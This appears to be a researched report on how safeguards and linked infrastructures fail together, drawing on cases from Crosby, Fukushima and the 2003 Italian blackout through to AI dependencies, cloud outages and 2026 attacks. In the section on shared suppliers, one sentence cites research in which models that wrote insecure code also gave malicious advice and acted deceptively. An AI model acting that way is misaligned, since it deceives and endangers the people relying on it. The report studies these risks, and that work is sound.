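The Arkema plant at Crosby, near Houston, stored organic peroxides, chemicals that break down and can catch fire if they get too warm. Some needed constant refrigeration. The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation, *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby* (2018), describes the plant's safeguards against a power cut: emergency generators, liquid nitrogen for cooling, and refrigerated lorry trailers to which staff could move the stock.

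In 2013 a company team assessed these safeguards with a layer of protection analysis, which gives credit for each independent safeguard that makes an accident less likely. The team gave two credits to the generators, one to the nitrogen and one to moving the stock. These credits lowered the rated risk of a power cut from intolerable to tolerable, so the team recommended nothing further. A credit usually stands for a factor of ten, so four credits imply that all the safeguards would fail in only one out of 10,000 power cuts.

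Hurricane Harvey brought more than 1.5 metres of water to parts of the site. On Sunday 27 August, staff switched off most of the cold stores before the water reached the electrical equipment, and moved the peroxides into trailers. At about 2 am on Monday, the water reached the main transformers. The backup generators started automatically, but workers had to turn them off as the water rose. The flood also disabled the nitrogen piping. Then the forklifts and lorries began to fail, which left three of the nine trailers on low ground, where water got into their fuel tanks.

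Rescuers took the remaining staff off the site on Tuesday, and the authorities evacuated everyone within 1.5 miles. They kept open a highway through the zone because relief convoys needed it to reach flooded areas further east. The first trailer burned on Thursday, and 21 people sought medical attention after exposure to its fumes. Two more trailers burned on Friday, and responders deliberately burned the other six on Sunday.

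The CSB concluded that a smaller, 100-year flood might have disabled the nitrogen system but would probably have left the generators and trailers usable. The safeguards showed tail dependence, meaning they tended to fail together in extreme conditions, and testing each one on a dry day would not have revealed this.

A rare flood can contribute more to the risk than all the ordinary power cuts. Suppose a plant like this loses power three times in ten years and its safeguards all fail in one in 10,000 power cuts. Ordinary power cuts would then cause a fire about once in 33,000 years. A flood that disabled everything, even if it came only once in 3,000 years, would cause fires about eleven times as often.

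Under Arkema's own guidance, a safeguard did not count if the initiating event could disable it. The team considered a loss of power but did not record whether it had considered flooding as a cause. Long-serving employees could not remember more than 60 centimetres of water on the site. A 2007 map placed the whole site in a floodplain, and the company's insurer pointed this out in 2016, but almost none of the plant's employees seem to have known.

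### Fukushima and the risk of a whole site

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan relied on four layers of protection to keep radioactive material from escaping. The CSB summarises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigation of the 2011 accident. The earthquake damaged the electricity supply. The tsunami, more than 9 metres high, then flooded the main electrical equipment and the backup diesel generators. The flooding disabled three of the layers at once and left operators without the instruments and controls they needed for the fourth, limiting the damage from a severe accident. Three reactors lost their cooling, and their fuel melted.

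The maximum wave height in the original assessment was about 3 metres, based on a 1960 earthquake in Chile. A 2009 reassessment doubled this to about 6 metres. In response, the operator raised the motors on certain pumps but left the backup generators where they were.

Before Fukushima, safety analysts usually estimated the chance of core damage (severe overheating of the fuel) for one reactor at a time. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, but a tally of sites counts them as only one accident. The reactors also affected one another. Hydrogen from reactor 3 flowed through shared ventilation pipes into reactor 4's building and exploded there, although reactor 4 had no fuel in its core. Shared equipment helped reactors 5 and 6, which both got power from one surviving generator.

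The IAEA concluded that analysts need to consider combinations of natural hazards and their effects on several reactors at one site. A whole-site assessment therefore estimates how often a single accident would damage one, two or more reactors, and how much radioactive material they would release in total.

Accounting for events that damage more than one reactor can change risk estimates a great deal. Suppose that two reactors each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage per year, and that a tenth of this comes from events that damage both. An analyst who treated the reactors as independent would expect both to suffer core damage in the same year once in 100 million years. With the shared events, it happens about once in 100,000 years, a thousand times as often. The chance that at least one reactor suffers core damage in a given year falls slightly, from 2 in 10,000 to 1.9 in 10,000.

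In the earlier example of two hazards, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance, the same fraction of shared events made joint disasters only eleven times as frequent as they would be if the hazards were independent. The error from assuming independence is larger for reactors because core damage is rarer, so two independent accidents would almost never coincide. The assumption is therefore most misleading for the safest equipment.

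The one-tenth share is an illustration. It could be much higher on a coast exposed to tsunamis, and lower where most of the danger comes from faults inside each reactor. The estimate for a single reactor can also rise, because analysts can no longer assume its neighbours will have spare crews and equipment.

### How many industrial accidents do natural hazards trigger?

Ricci and colleagues searched six accident databases and found 9,100 natech accidents over about 70 years, or 1 per cent of all the records.

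| Database | All records | Natech accidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Response Center | 852,159 | 7,752 | 0.9% |
| ARIA (mostly France) | 52,598 | 1,028 | 2.0% |
| MHIDAS (worldwide) | 14,000 | 170 | 1.2% |
| Institution of Chemical Engineers (worldwide) | 10,500 | 113 | 1.1% |
| eMARS (mostly European Union) | 1,015 | 24 | 2.4% |
| CONCAWE (European oil pipelines) | 756 | 13 | 1.7% |
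| Total | 931,028 | 9,100 | 1.0% |

The true share is probably higher. The researchers counted natech accidents only in certain industries, leaving out nuclear power, agriculture and mining, but divided that count by the records for every industry. Most of the data come from the US National Response Center, which takes spill reports from the public and does not always verify them. The combined database contains 7,925 natech accidents in North America and only 67 in Asia, although Asia had more than twice as many natural disasters. Gaps in reporting must explain much of that difference.

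Other counts are higher. Casson Moreno and colleagues cite a 1995 study that put the share at up to 5 per cent, which they consider a probable underestimate because minor accidents may go unreported. In France, BARPI's *Inventaire des incidents et accidents technologiques survenus en 2025* (2026) lists 49 events linked to extreme heat or forest fires. The environment ministry (Ministère de la Transition écologique, 2026) counted 1,534 industrial incidents and accidents in 2025, so heat and forest fires alone had a part in about 3 per cent. BARPI includes events that heat merely contributed to or made worse, which raises the figure.

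These percentages are the shares of recorded accidents that natural hazards set off. A planner in Houston instead needs to know the chance of an accident if a hurricane strikes. According to the CSB, US industrial sites reported 102 releases during Harvey that the storm had caused in some way. In 44 of them, plants were burning off gas in a controlled way as they shut down or restarted. One storm can therefore cause dozens of accidents in a region even if storms cause only a small percentage of accidents nationally.

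Most natech accidents are much milder than the three cases described here. Of the accidents Ricci and colleagues found, about 45 per cent were releases with no further short-term consequences, and only 210 records include deaths or injuries. Earthquakes triggered about 2 per cent of the accidents they found. Kocaeli, Crosby and Fukushima are well known because so many barriers failed, which makes them useful for studying how barriers fail together, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens.

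In France, industrial accidents triggered by natural hazards ("natech" accidents) have had no major consequences outside industrial sites, but their number has risen over 15 years. French rules leave natural hazards out of the probability calculations for these sites. Hennion and colleagues recommend including all but the most exceptional hazards. For the exceptional ones, they want operators to check whether their safeguards would still work if roads, power, water and telephones also failed.

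### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Safeguards that rely on AI can also fail together. Suppose a water company uses one AI program to run its pumps, another to detect faults and a third to advise engineers in an emergency. If all three depend on the same model or data centre, one outage could remove the controls, the alarm and the advice together. A chemical engineer would not count the alarm and the advice as separate safeguards, because a safeguard counts only if it is independent of both the initiating event and the other safeguards.

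The water company could also repeat the Crosby team's mistake by planning for an AI outage without considering what might cause one. It might then choose a fallback that would fail in the same power cut or cyberattack that disabled the AI.

An earthquake damages what is near it, so Istanbul could send foam and pumps to AKSA, and foreign firefighters could come to Izmit with working equipment. A faulty software update, however, can reach customers on several continents within hours, including those who would otherwise help. A flood map can show which factories share a floodplain, but the locations of two companies reveal little about whether they use the same AI model. But software failures often leave pipes, roads and tanks intact. If engineers can restore the earlier version, recovery may take hours, whereas the Tüpraş refinery needed a year to bring all its units back into operation.

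The comparison is weakest for deliberate misuse. Natural hazards do not choose targets, so records of past floods and earthquakes give at least a rough idea of how often they will strike a given place. Attackers can look for the least protected site, wait until its safeguards are down, and adapt to new defenses. After 1999, the Tüpraş refinery increased its firefighting water fivefold and prepared a plan for four simultaneous fires. An attacker who learned of those measures could change plans, while the next earthquake will occur regardless of them.

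## When does linking infrastructures spread failures, and when does it stop them?

An earthquake or flood can disable a plant's water and power together by striking both. Even without such an event, one infrastructure's failure can cause another's. A power cut can disable the telephone network, and engineers who cannot phone one another take longer to restore the power. But links can also help with recovery, as when one country's grid restarts another's. Network scientists have reached opposite conclusions about whether more links make infrastructures safer, mostly because their models differ in what a link does.

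### Four kinds of interdependence

In *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) gave researchers a common vocabulary for four kinds of link between infrastructures. Physical links carry goods or energy. For example, a gas-fired power station needs a pipeline, and the pipeline's compressors may need electricity. Cyber links carry information, such as readings sent from substations to a grid's control room. A geographic link exists where one local event can damage both systems, as when a bridge carries a power cable and a telephone line. Logical links cover the rest and usually work through prices, rules or human decisions. If electricity is cheaper abroad, traders import it, and the country comes to rely on its neighbours' power lines.

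According to the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), most analyses focus on physical and cyber links and, to a lesser extent, geographic ones, although logical links matter too. One reason may be that engineers can map pipes and data cables but not trading habits.

"Interdependence" is a loose name for some of these links. The cable and the telephone line do not depend on each other, and the bridge is a common cause of failure for both. Other links run only one way. In *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models*, Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues (2008) simulated Italy's high-voltage grid together with the internet network that serves Italian universities and research institutes. In their model, a network node shut down if the power at the nearest point of supply fell too far, but the grid did not depend on the network. Small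 failures in the grid could still disconnect the research network completely, as Banerjee, Das and Sen (2017) note in *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks*.

When two infrastructures depend on each other, a failure in one can spread to the other and then return to make the original failure worse. If only one depends on the other, a failure can spread but can't return. A data centre and a power grid would depend on each other if the data centre drew its power from the grid and also ran the software that controls the grid.

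### How two paired networks collapse

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) introduced the best-known model of such loops in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. It has two networks, which they compare to a power grid and the communication network that controls it. Both have the same number of nodes, joined at random. Each node in the grid has one partner in the communication network, and neither partner works without the other.

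The cascade begins when a random share of the grid's nodes fails. Their partners in the communication network then fail too. The losses break the grid into fragments, and the model treats only the largest as working, so nodes in the smaller fragments fail along with their partners. This breaks up the communication network, which disables more of the grid, and so on. The process stops when the surviving nodes form one connected group in both networks, or when only tiny fragments remain.

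The result depends on p, the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, and k, the average number of links that a node has within its own network. Let W be the share of nodes that still work at the end. In a single large random network,

W = p × (1 − e^(−kW))

The part in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working group. A paired node needs such a link in both networks, so for two networks with the same k the equations reduce to

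W = p × (1 − e^(−kW))²

If W is very small, the bracket is roughly kW. In the single network, the right-hand side is then about pkW, so a small working group can sustain itself as long as pk is greater than 1. As p falls towards 1/k, the group shrinks smoothly to nothing. For the pair, the right-hand side is about pk²W², which is less than W when W is tiny, so a small working group cannot sustain itself. The pair's working group shrinks to a minimum size of 1.2564/k when p falls to 2.4554/k, and any further loss destroys it entirely.

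With an average of four links per node, a single network collapses after losing 75 per cent of its nodes, and a pair after about 39 per cent. Solving the two equations shows how differently they approach collapse:

| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two paired networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
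| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

At the threshold itself, about 31 per cent of the paired nodes still work, and a slightly larger initial failure leaves none. (The abstract of a 2009 draft by Buldyrev and colleagues prints the constant as 2.445, but the derivation in the same draft gives 2.4554, which is the correct solution of the equation.)

Near the threshold, the cascade goes through a long, slow stage in which each step disables only a few more nodes, and then the rest fail quickly. During the slow stage, an operator who judged the danger by the rate of loss might see little reason for alarm. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, suggest that a small intervention at this stage could stop the collapse.

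A single network with a few very well-connected hubs withstands random failures well, because most failures miss the hubs. When two networks depend on each other, the hubs become a weakness, because a hub can depend on a node in the other network that has only one or two links and is easily cut off.

Backup power can make the collapse gradual again, because nodes with their own supply no longer need a partner in the other network. In a review, Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010) describe two networks with an average of 2.5 links per node. When 70 per cent of the nodes in the first network and 60 per cent in the second needed a partner, the pair collapsed abruptly after the first had lost about 25 per cent of its nodes. When only 20 per cent of the first network's nodes needed a partner, the pair failed gradually, and only after the first had lost about 40 per cent of its nodes, even though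 the share needing a partner in the second network was higher, at 75 per cent.

Banerjee and colleagues point out that the model treats power stations, substations and consumers as identical nodes. It also assumes that the part of the network that stays connected still works, although that part might have too few power stations to supply its consumers. Valdez and colleagues, who include Buldyrev, say that such models demonstrate possible mechanisms but do not make precise predictions about particular systems. The 39 per cent figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how much damage a real grid could survive.

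### Links that carry control signals

In the Buldyrev model, links between the communication network and the grid can only do harm, because the communication nodes do nothing useful for the grid. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested what happens when the communication network is useful to the grid.

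They also used a more realistic model of how blackouts spread. When a power line fails, its current shifts to other lines, which may overload and fail in turn. The next line to fail can be hundreds of miles away, whereas in simpler models failures pass only between neighbours. A control centre that can see an overload has a chance to cut supply or demand at the right places before the line fails.

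Korkali and colleagues used data on the Polish power grid, which has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links. They made a communication network by copying the grid's layout and randomly rewiring 10 per cent of the copy's links. Then they disabled 5 per cent of the nodes at random and calculated how likely the grid was to keep serving at least half of its demand. They repeated this for three designs, varying the share of the grid's nodes connected to the communication network from none to all.

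In the first design, batteries keep the communication nodes running through any power cut. In the second, a communication node can lose power, and its chance of failing depends on how much local demand the grid has cut. If the grid cuts half the demand somewhere, the node there fails half the time. In the third, a communication node's failure also immediately shuts down the generators and consumers at its partner node in the grid.

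More connections made the grid steadily more robust in the first two designs and steadily less robust in the third. In the first two, the links helped the control centre stop overloads from spreading, and when a communication node failed, the centre only lost the ability to monitor and control one place. In the third, each new link also let failures in the communication network spread directly into the grid, and this harm outweighed the benefit of the extra control.

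The paper calls the third design "extreme (and unrealistic)", because engineers try to prevent communication failures from causing power failures. But Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, make a similar assumption, because a generator that loses contact with its control centre can usually keep running, but its own protection may shut it down if the grid is already under stress. When they simulated the flow of power, an interdependent grid served much less of its demand after a failure than an isolated one. With a simple scheme for cutting demand, the interdependent grid could not survive the loss of more than 10 per cent of the network. They designed a better scheme that keeps the remaining communication nodes supplied with power, which stops the cascade from passing between the networks.

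The two papers therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. The main question is whether equipment keeps running or shuts down when it loses its control signal, which engineers can test for a particular grid.

Korkali and colleagues probably overstate the benefit of adding more links. Their simulated grid has no central control when it has no connections, so the results partly measure the value of having any control, which real grids have had for decades. The simulated control centre also always chooses the best response, and its commands arrive unaltered. The results therefore do not cover an attacker or a faulty program that sends harmful commands to every connected node, an important omission if operators hand the control centre's job to AI.

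Too little communication can also be dangerous. In August 2003, operators in Ohio did not notice that several power lines had failed, and the blackout that followed affected 50 million people in North America. Parandehgheibi and colleagues attribute the blackout to a lack of real-time monitoring and rapid control.

### Links that carry load

Neighbouring power grids exchange electricity as well as information. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) uses a sandpile model to study links between grids, with grains of sand standing for load. Grains land on nodes at random. When a node holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and passes one grain along each link, which may make its neighbours topple too. Most cascades are small, but a few spread through nearly the whole network.

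Each network in the main simulation had 2,000 nodes, each with three internal links. When the share of nodes that also had a link to the other network rose from 0.1 to about 7.5 per cent, cascades that toppled more than half of one network became about 70 per cent less likely. Each network absorbed excess load from the other, and because most cascades are small, that load seldom came back.

Beyond about 7.5 per cent, large cascades became more likely again. More links let more failures spread from the neighbouring network. They also gave the nodes more capacity, so the networks carried more load on average, which could make cascades larger.

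The best number of links depends on which failures an operator wants to avoid. Complete isolation was best for preventing cascades of up to about 50 nodes. Links that protected one network from its largest cascades also made the largest cascades across both networks somewhat bigger. This increase almost disappeared when the researchers redirected existing links to the other network instead of adding new ones, so most of it came from the extra load that new links add.

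The safest number of links may also differ between two connected networks. When one network had three internal links per node and the other had four, the weaker network was safest with about 5 per cent of nodes linked to the other network, and the stronger one with about 30 per cent.

The model simulates sand, which does not follow the laws of electricity, so these percentages are no guide to building power lines. But the researchers found a similar benefit when they used the layouts of two real grids in the south-eastern United States, which have 439 and 504 nodes and eight lines between them. The largest cascades in one grid became smaller as the researchers raised the number of connecting lines from zero to eight and then to 16.

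In simulations by Korkali and colleagues, the best choice was always to connect either every node or none, never some number in between. This is compatible with the sandpile result because their links carried control signals, whereas the links in Brummitt and colleagues' model carried load that could come back.

### What happened in Italy in 2003

Papers on interdependent networks often use the blackout that hit almost all of Italy on 28 September 2003 as their main example. Buldyrev and colleagues wrote that the shutdown of power stations disabled parts of the internet, "which in turn caused further breakdown of power stations". Their maps of Italy show this happening in stages. Havlin and colleagues call the same maps a "cartoon" of a typical cascade in the model. Valdez and colleagues still wrote in 2020 that failures in other networks had accelerated the grid's failure.

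The official investigation by UCTE, the association of grid operators in continental Europe, describes a different sequence (*Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout*, 2004). At 03:01 a heavily loaded power line in Switzerland sagged too close to a tree and shut down. The operators tried to reconnect it, but an automatic device that protects nearby generators from sudden shocks blocked the attempt. Much of the current shifted to a second Swiss line, which could carry the overload for only about 15 minutes.

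Under the Swiss control centre's checklist for losing the first line, the operator was supposed to ask Italy to generate more power and to stop pumping water into its hydroelectric reservoirs, which was using about 3,500 megawatts. Italy could have stopped the pumps within about five minutes, and UCTE concluded that this would have made the system secure again. But the Swiss operator phoned Rome at 03:11 and asked only for a 300-megawatt cut in imports. The Italians made the cut, but it was too small. At 03:25 the second line also sagged into a tree and shut down.

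The remaining lines into Italy overloaded, and within about 12 seconds automatic protection had cut the country off. Italy lost imports equal to about a quarter of its demand. Automatic systems disconnected pumps and consumers to balance supply and demand, but voltage had already collapsed in the north, and power stations were shutting down to prevent damage. The whole system failed two and a half minutes after Italy was cut off.

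UCTE names four root causes: the failure to reconnect the first line, the operators' lack of urgency, the instability in Italy as it separated, and possibly inadequate tree cutting. None is a telecommunications failure. At 06:31, about three hours after the collapse, a telecommunications outage left the national control centre in Rome unable to monitor the grid around Florence and north of Rome. A second outage, at 08:50, did the same for Naples and Palermo. Engineers had to visit some substations in person. UCTE says the first outage had little effect on the time needed to restore power, but the second further complicated the work.

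Buldyrev and colleagues support their account of the blackout by citing Rosato and colleagues, who say only that communication failures hampered the "restore phase". The loop between power and communications therefore slowed the recovery but did not cause the collapse.

UCTE's investigation was not independent, because its committee included representatives of the grid operators involved. The Italian and French energy regulators (AEEG and CRE, 2004) declined a joint inquiry with the Swiss energy office because grid companies would have taken part. The Swiss and Italian operators also disagree about whether the caller mentioned the failed line. There is therefore reason to be cautious about how UCTE divides the blame, but less reason to doubt the order of events, which instruments in several countries recorded.

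In the Italian blackout, trade was a more important link than the internet. The lines into Italy were heavily loaded even at three in the morning, when demand is near its lowest, because foreign electricity was cheaper. European countries first connected their grids to help one another in emergencies, but UCTE says the growth of trade led operators to run the lines ever closer to their limits. The Swiss energy office, SFOE, considered the events in UCTE's interim report only the trigger of the blackout, and called for binding rules on electricity trading. In Brummitt and colleagues' model, new links create a similar problem by adding load.

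Italy could lose its links to the rest of Europe without a blackout. In May 1993 most of the country was also cut off and lost about 4,100 megawatts of imports. Its emergency plan stabilised the grid by automatically disconnecting pumps and consumers. This worked because the separation caused no other instability that time.

The same links later helped Italy recover from the 2003 blackout. By 06:30 engineers had reconnected most of the north-west to the French grid. Several attempts to restart Sicily's grid on its own failed, so it had to wait for power from the mainland. Sicily was the last region to recover, more than 18 hours after the blackout began.

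### Are such accidents inevitable?

The European Commission's research centre, JRC, found a common pattern in several large blackouts. A trivial event, such as a power line touching a tree, combined with other problems to cause a chain of failures. Perrow had described this kind of accident in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

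Perrow's theory concerns systems that are both tightly coupled, in his narrower sense of having too little slack, and complex in their interactions. In such systems, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see at the time. A university is complex, but people there can usually fix a mistake before it spreads. A dam has little slack, but its parts interact in simple ways. A nuclear plant has both properties, so Perrow expected small faults to combine occasionally into an accident that nobody foresaw. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system's design, not because they are frequent.

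Perrow doubted that better safety equipment or management could remove the danger. Each new safety device adds another part that can interact with the rest. Complex interactions require on-site staff who are free to improvise, but tight coupling requires central control and strict procedures. He thought that no organisation could fully provide both.

His critics, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some do, and called them high-reliability organisations. On a US Navy aircraft carrier, orders normally follow rank. But when aircraft are landing, the people with the relevant expertise take charge, and even junior sailors can stop a landing. These organisations train constantly, keep spare staff and equipment, and encourage people to report their own mistakes.

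Both theories are hard to test. We would expect decades without a disaster from a very reliable organisation, but also from a dangerous one that has an accident once a century. The Berkeley group also chose organisations with good records and, in the navy's case, a very large budget. Many accidents that seem to fit Perrow's theory have simpler explanations. At the Arkema plant in Crosby, for example, the insurer had pointed out the flood risk a year before the flood.

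Each theory fits a different part of the Italian blackout. For the first 24 minutes, the remedy was on a checklist, and a second operator or better training might have been enough. ETRANS, the Swiss control centre, had only one operator on duty that night. It later began recruiting so it could have two, and Swiss and Italian operators began training together. High-reliability researchers would recommend similar changes, though this failure occurred between two companies in different countries rather than within one chain of command.

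The last two and a half minutes look more like Perrow's kind of accident. Generators shut down to avoid damage, as their designers intended, but each shutdown left less power for the rest of the country. Nobody in the control room could have diagnosed this and acted in time. UCTE says nobody could have foreseen the instability from experience with the European grid.

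## What new dependencies does AI create between infrastructures?

Many of the links that AI adds between infrastructures run through software contracts and distant data centres, and a water company may not know which of them it shares with the local power company. By contrast, investigators could trace the Italian blackout of 2003 line by line because grid operators know where their cables run. The links that AI adds arise in three ways. AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, and the companies that supply them increasingly use AI. Many operators rely on the same few models and cloud providers (companies that rent out computing power), so one fault can reach all of them. AI also finds flaws in software faster than people can safely repair them. After a run of attacks and outages in the autumn of 2026, many people suspected that such links were already failing, but the evidence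 supports this for only some of the events.

### AI and infrastructure need each other

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, while the data centres that run it need power, water and telecommunications. The paper also expects AI to replace staff gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when something fails. In Italy, engineers visited substations after the telecommunications went down. A company that no longer employed such engineers would have to wait for its software to work again, which might not happen until power was restored.

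The danger of this loop depends on what the AI does. A grid operator can manage for a day without a program that only forecasts electricity demand, but losing one that opens and closes switches could cause a power cut. That would stop the data centre once its backup generators ran out of fuel. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of AI that controls the water supply used to cool the data centres that run AI. They suggest that a single fault there could have much wider consequences, but do not describe a plant where this has happened.

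The best-documented loop involves electricity demand rather than AI control. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States made the local voltage dip six times in quick succession, according to a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Data centres protect their computers from such dips by switching to backup power. Many had equipment that counted the dips and, after three within a minute, kept them on backup until somebody reconnected them by hand. About 1,500 megawatts of demand, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, left the grid almost at once.

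The grid then had too much power, so its frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to lower the voltage. There was no blackout, and the computers kept running, but the operators had not expected so much demand to disappear at once. It was sensible for each data centre to protect itself, but many of them doing so at the same moment created the danger. A larger loss could make power stations shut down to protect themselves, as they did in Italy.

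The review covered data centres in general, most of which were not built to run AI. AI matters here mainly because it leads to more and larger data centres. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey projection that data centres worldwide will need 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, compared with about 60 in 2023. AI could account for about 70 per cent of that capacity.

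This growth may also strengthen the grid. Krejsa, in *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, argues that demand from data centres is paying for a modernisation of the American power grid that no other critical infrastructure is receiving. US Energy Department officials told Federal News Network, in *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), that AI is helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another. This work could reveal some of the dependencies that AI helps create.

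AI may be less useful once a cascade has begun. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI systems designed for statistically measurable uncertainty struggle with cascading failures, which go beyond what their training assumed. If so, years of good performance in normal conditions would be weak evidence of how a system would behave in a crisis.

### Many operators, few suppliers

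In a January 2024 paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warned about how much information and software a handful of cloud companies hold. They think several large outages have since shown the risk.

One of the largest cloud outages began at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia on 20 October 2025. By Amazon's account, two copies of an automatic program interfered with each other and erased the entry that told other computers where to find a database service. Amazon restored the entry within about three hours, but full recovery took about 15 hours because many of its other services used the database, and some had built up backlogs or lost track of their own machines. Customers who lost service included British banks and the messaging app Signal.

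This was a cascade inside Amazon and a common cause of failure for its customers. Some of them may not have known that they depended on Amazon's computers in Virginia, since a company can buy software from a supplier that rents those computers.

AI services could fail in the same way, and some organisations think the consequences would be worse. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that American government, defence and infrastructure bodies are rapidly adopting AI systems that act without human oversight, so a disrupted data centre could cause failures elsewhere. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that a single attack on the AI sector could spread across several industries, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). Amazon's outage makes the mechanism credible, but it does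 not show how many water or power companies would lose an essential function if one AI provider failed.

Wrong answers from a working model are harder to notice than an outage, so they may for some time mislead every company that uses the model. Kolt and colleagues point out that companies adapt the same general-purpose models to many tasks, so a minor defect in one model can spread to all its uses. The defect can take different forms in different uses. Kolt and colleagues cite research in which models that wrote insecure code also tended to give malicious advice and act deceptively.

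Using models from different companies reduces the risk of shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them in different ways.

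Some of this agreement probably arises because one wrong answer to a question is often more tempting than the others. Answering test questions also differs greatly from running a pumping station. Still, the study suggests that a second model protects better against outages than against mistakes. An operator who bought a backup from another company could keep working when the first provider failed, but might get the same bad advice from both. In the beta-factor model, the share of failures with a common cause would be higher for errors than for outages, and combining them into one figure for "AI failure" would hide this difference.

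### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

When someone discovers a flaw in widely used software, defenders try to install a fix, called a patch, before attackers exploit the flaw. But a patch changes a working system, so careful companies test it first. AI shortens the search for flaws far more than it shortens this testing. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic.

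Even very reliable patches become a problem when there are this many. Suppose each patch independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an outage, and skipping some tests doubles that chance.

| Patches installed in a week | Chance of an outage with full testing | Chance of an outage with rushed testing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 4% |
| 100 | 10% | 18% |
| 500 | 39% | 63% |

The rush can also link outages at companies that have no connection with each other. Suppose two banks each install 20 fully tested patches in a normal week, but 500 in one week out of ten, when AI has found a batch of flaws. If their busy weeks fell independently, both banks would have an outage in the same week about 0.3 per cent of the time. If they respond to the same discoveries, their busy weeks coincide and the figure rises to about 1.6 per cent, even though each bank's own risk stays the same.

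These figures don't count the successful attacks that patching prevents. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, speaking to Forlini, compared patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He expects the number of newly discovered flaws to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. That is plausible for old software but less certain for new software, which companies write faster with AI. Each more capable model may also find flaws that the last one missed.

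### The attacks on supermarket refrigerators

On 12 October 2026 attackers took control of refrigeration systems in French shops and raised the temperature. The French government counted 700 affected supermarkets. On 2 November the same thing happened in at least nine other countries. *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (Coker, 2026) lists Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden. One Swedish shop found its refrigerators and freezers set to 50 °C.

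Investigators know most about how the French attack worked. They blamed outdated remote-control modules made by Danfoss and Copeland, according to ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). Danfoss said most of the affected products were too old to receive security updates. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the French refrigerators were connected directly to the internet with default passwords.

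The second wave looked similar, but as of early November nobody had confirmed its cause or who was behind it. The EU's food commissioner, Christophe Hansen, called the incidents a deliberate attempt to disrupt the food supply, which is a reasonable guess about the motive, but nobody had claimed responsibility for either attack.

Investigators have not attributed either wave to AI. An executive at the security company Claroty told Coker that AI lets attackers quickly scan networks for weaknesses. This is true in general, but it is not evidence that these attackers used AI, and default passwords are easy to exploit without it.

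The shops failed together because somebody attacked similar vulnerable equipment in all of them, so the failures had a common cause and did not cascade from one shop to another. The damage was also limited to shops with that weakness. According to AFP's *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe* (2026), the second wave caused trouble in about 15 of Carrefour's 700 Belgian shops and in six of the roughly 800 shops of the Swedish chain Coop.

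The attacks do show how slowly companies make repairs after a clear warning. Sabcobel, a Belgian refrigeration company, told AFP that it began securing its installations after the French attack. Three weeks later about 10 per cent were still unprotected, including some in the shops affected on 2 November. If companies struggle to fix one well-publicised weakness in three weeks, they will leave many open when an AI model finds hundreds.

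### The American airspace outage

At about 3.30 pm Eastern time on 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States. Its contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. According to the agency's account in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), about 1,000 connection attempts hit the telecommunications network every four to five seconds and overwhelmed older equipment. Radar feeds and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. A radar site in Amarillo, Texas, was also sending too much traffic. The network recovered when L3Harris blocked both sites, and departures resumed at 8.15 pm.

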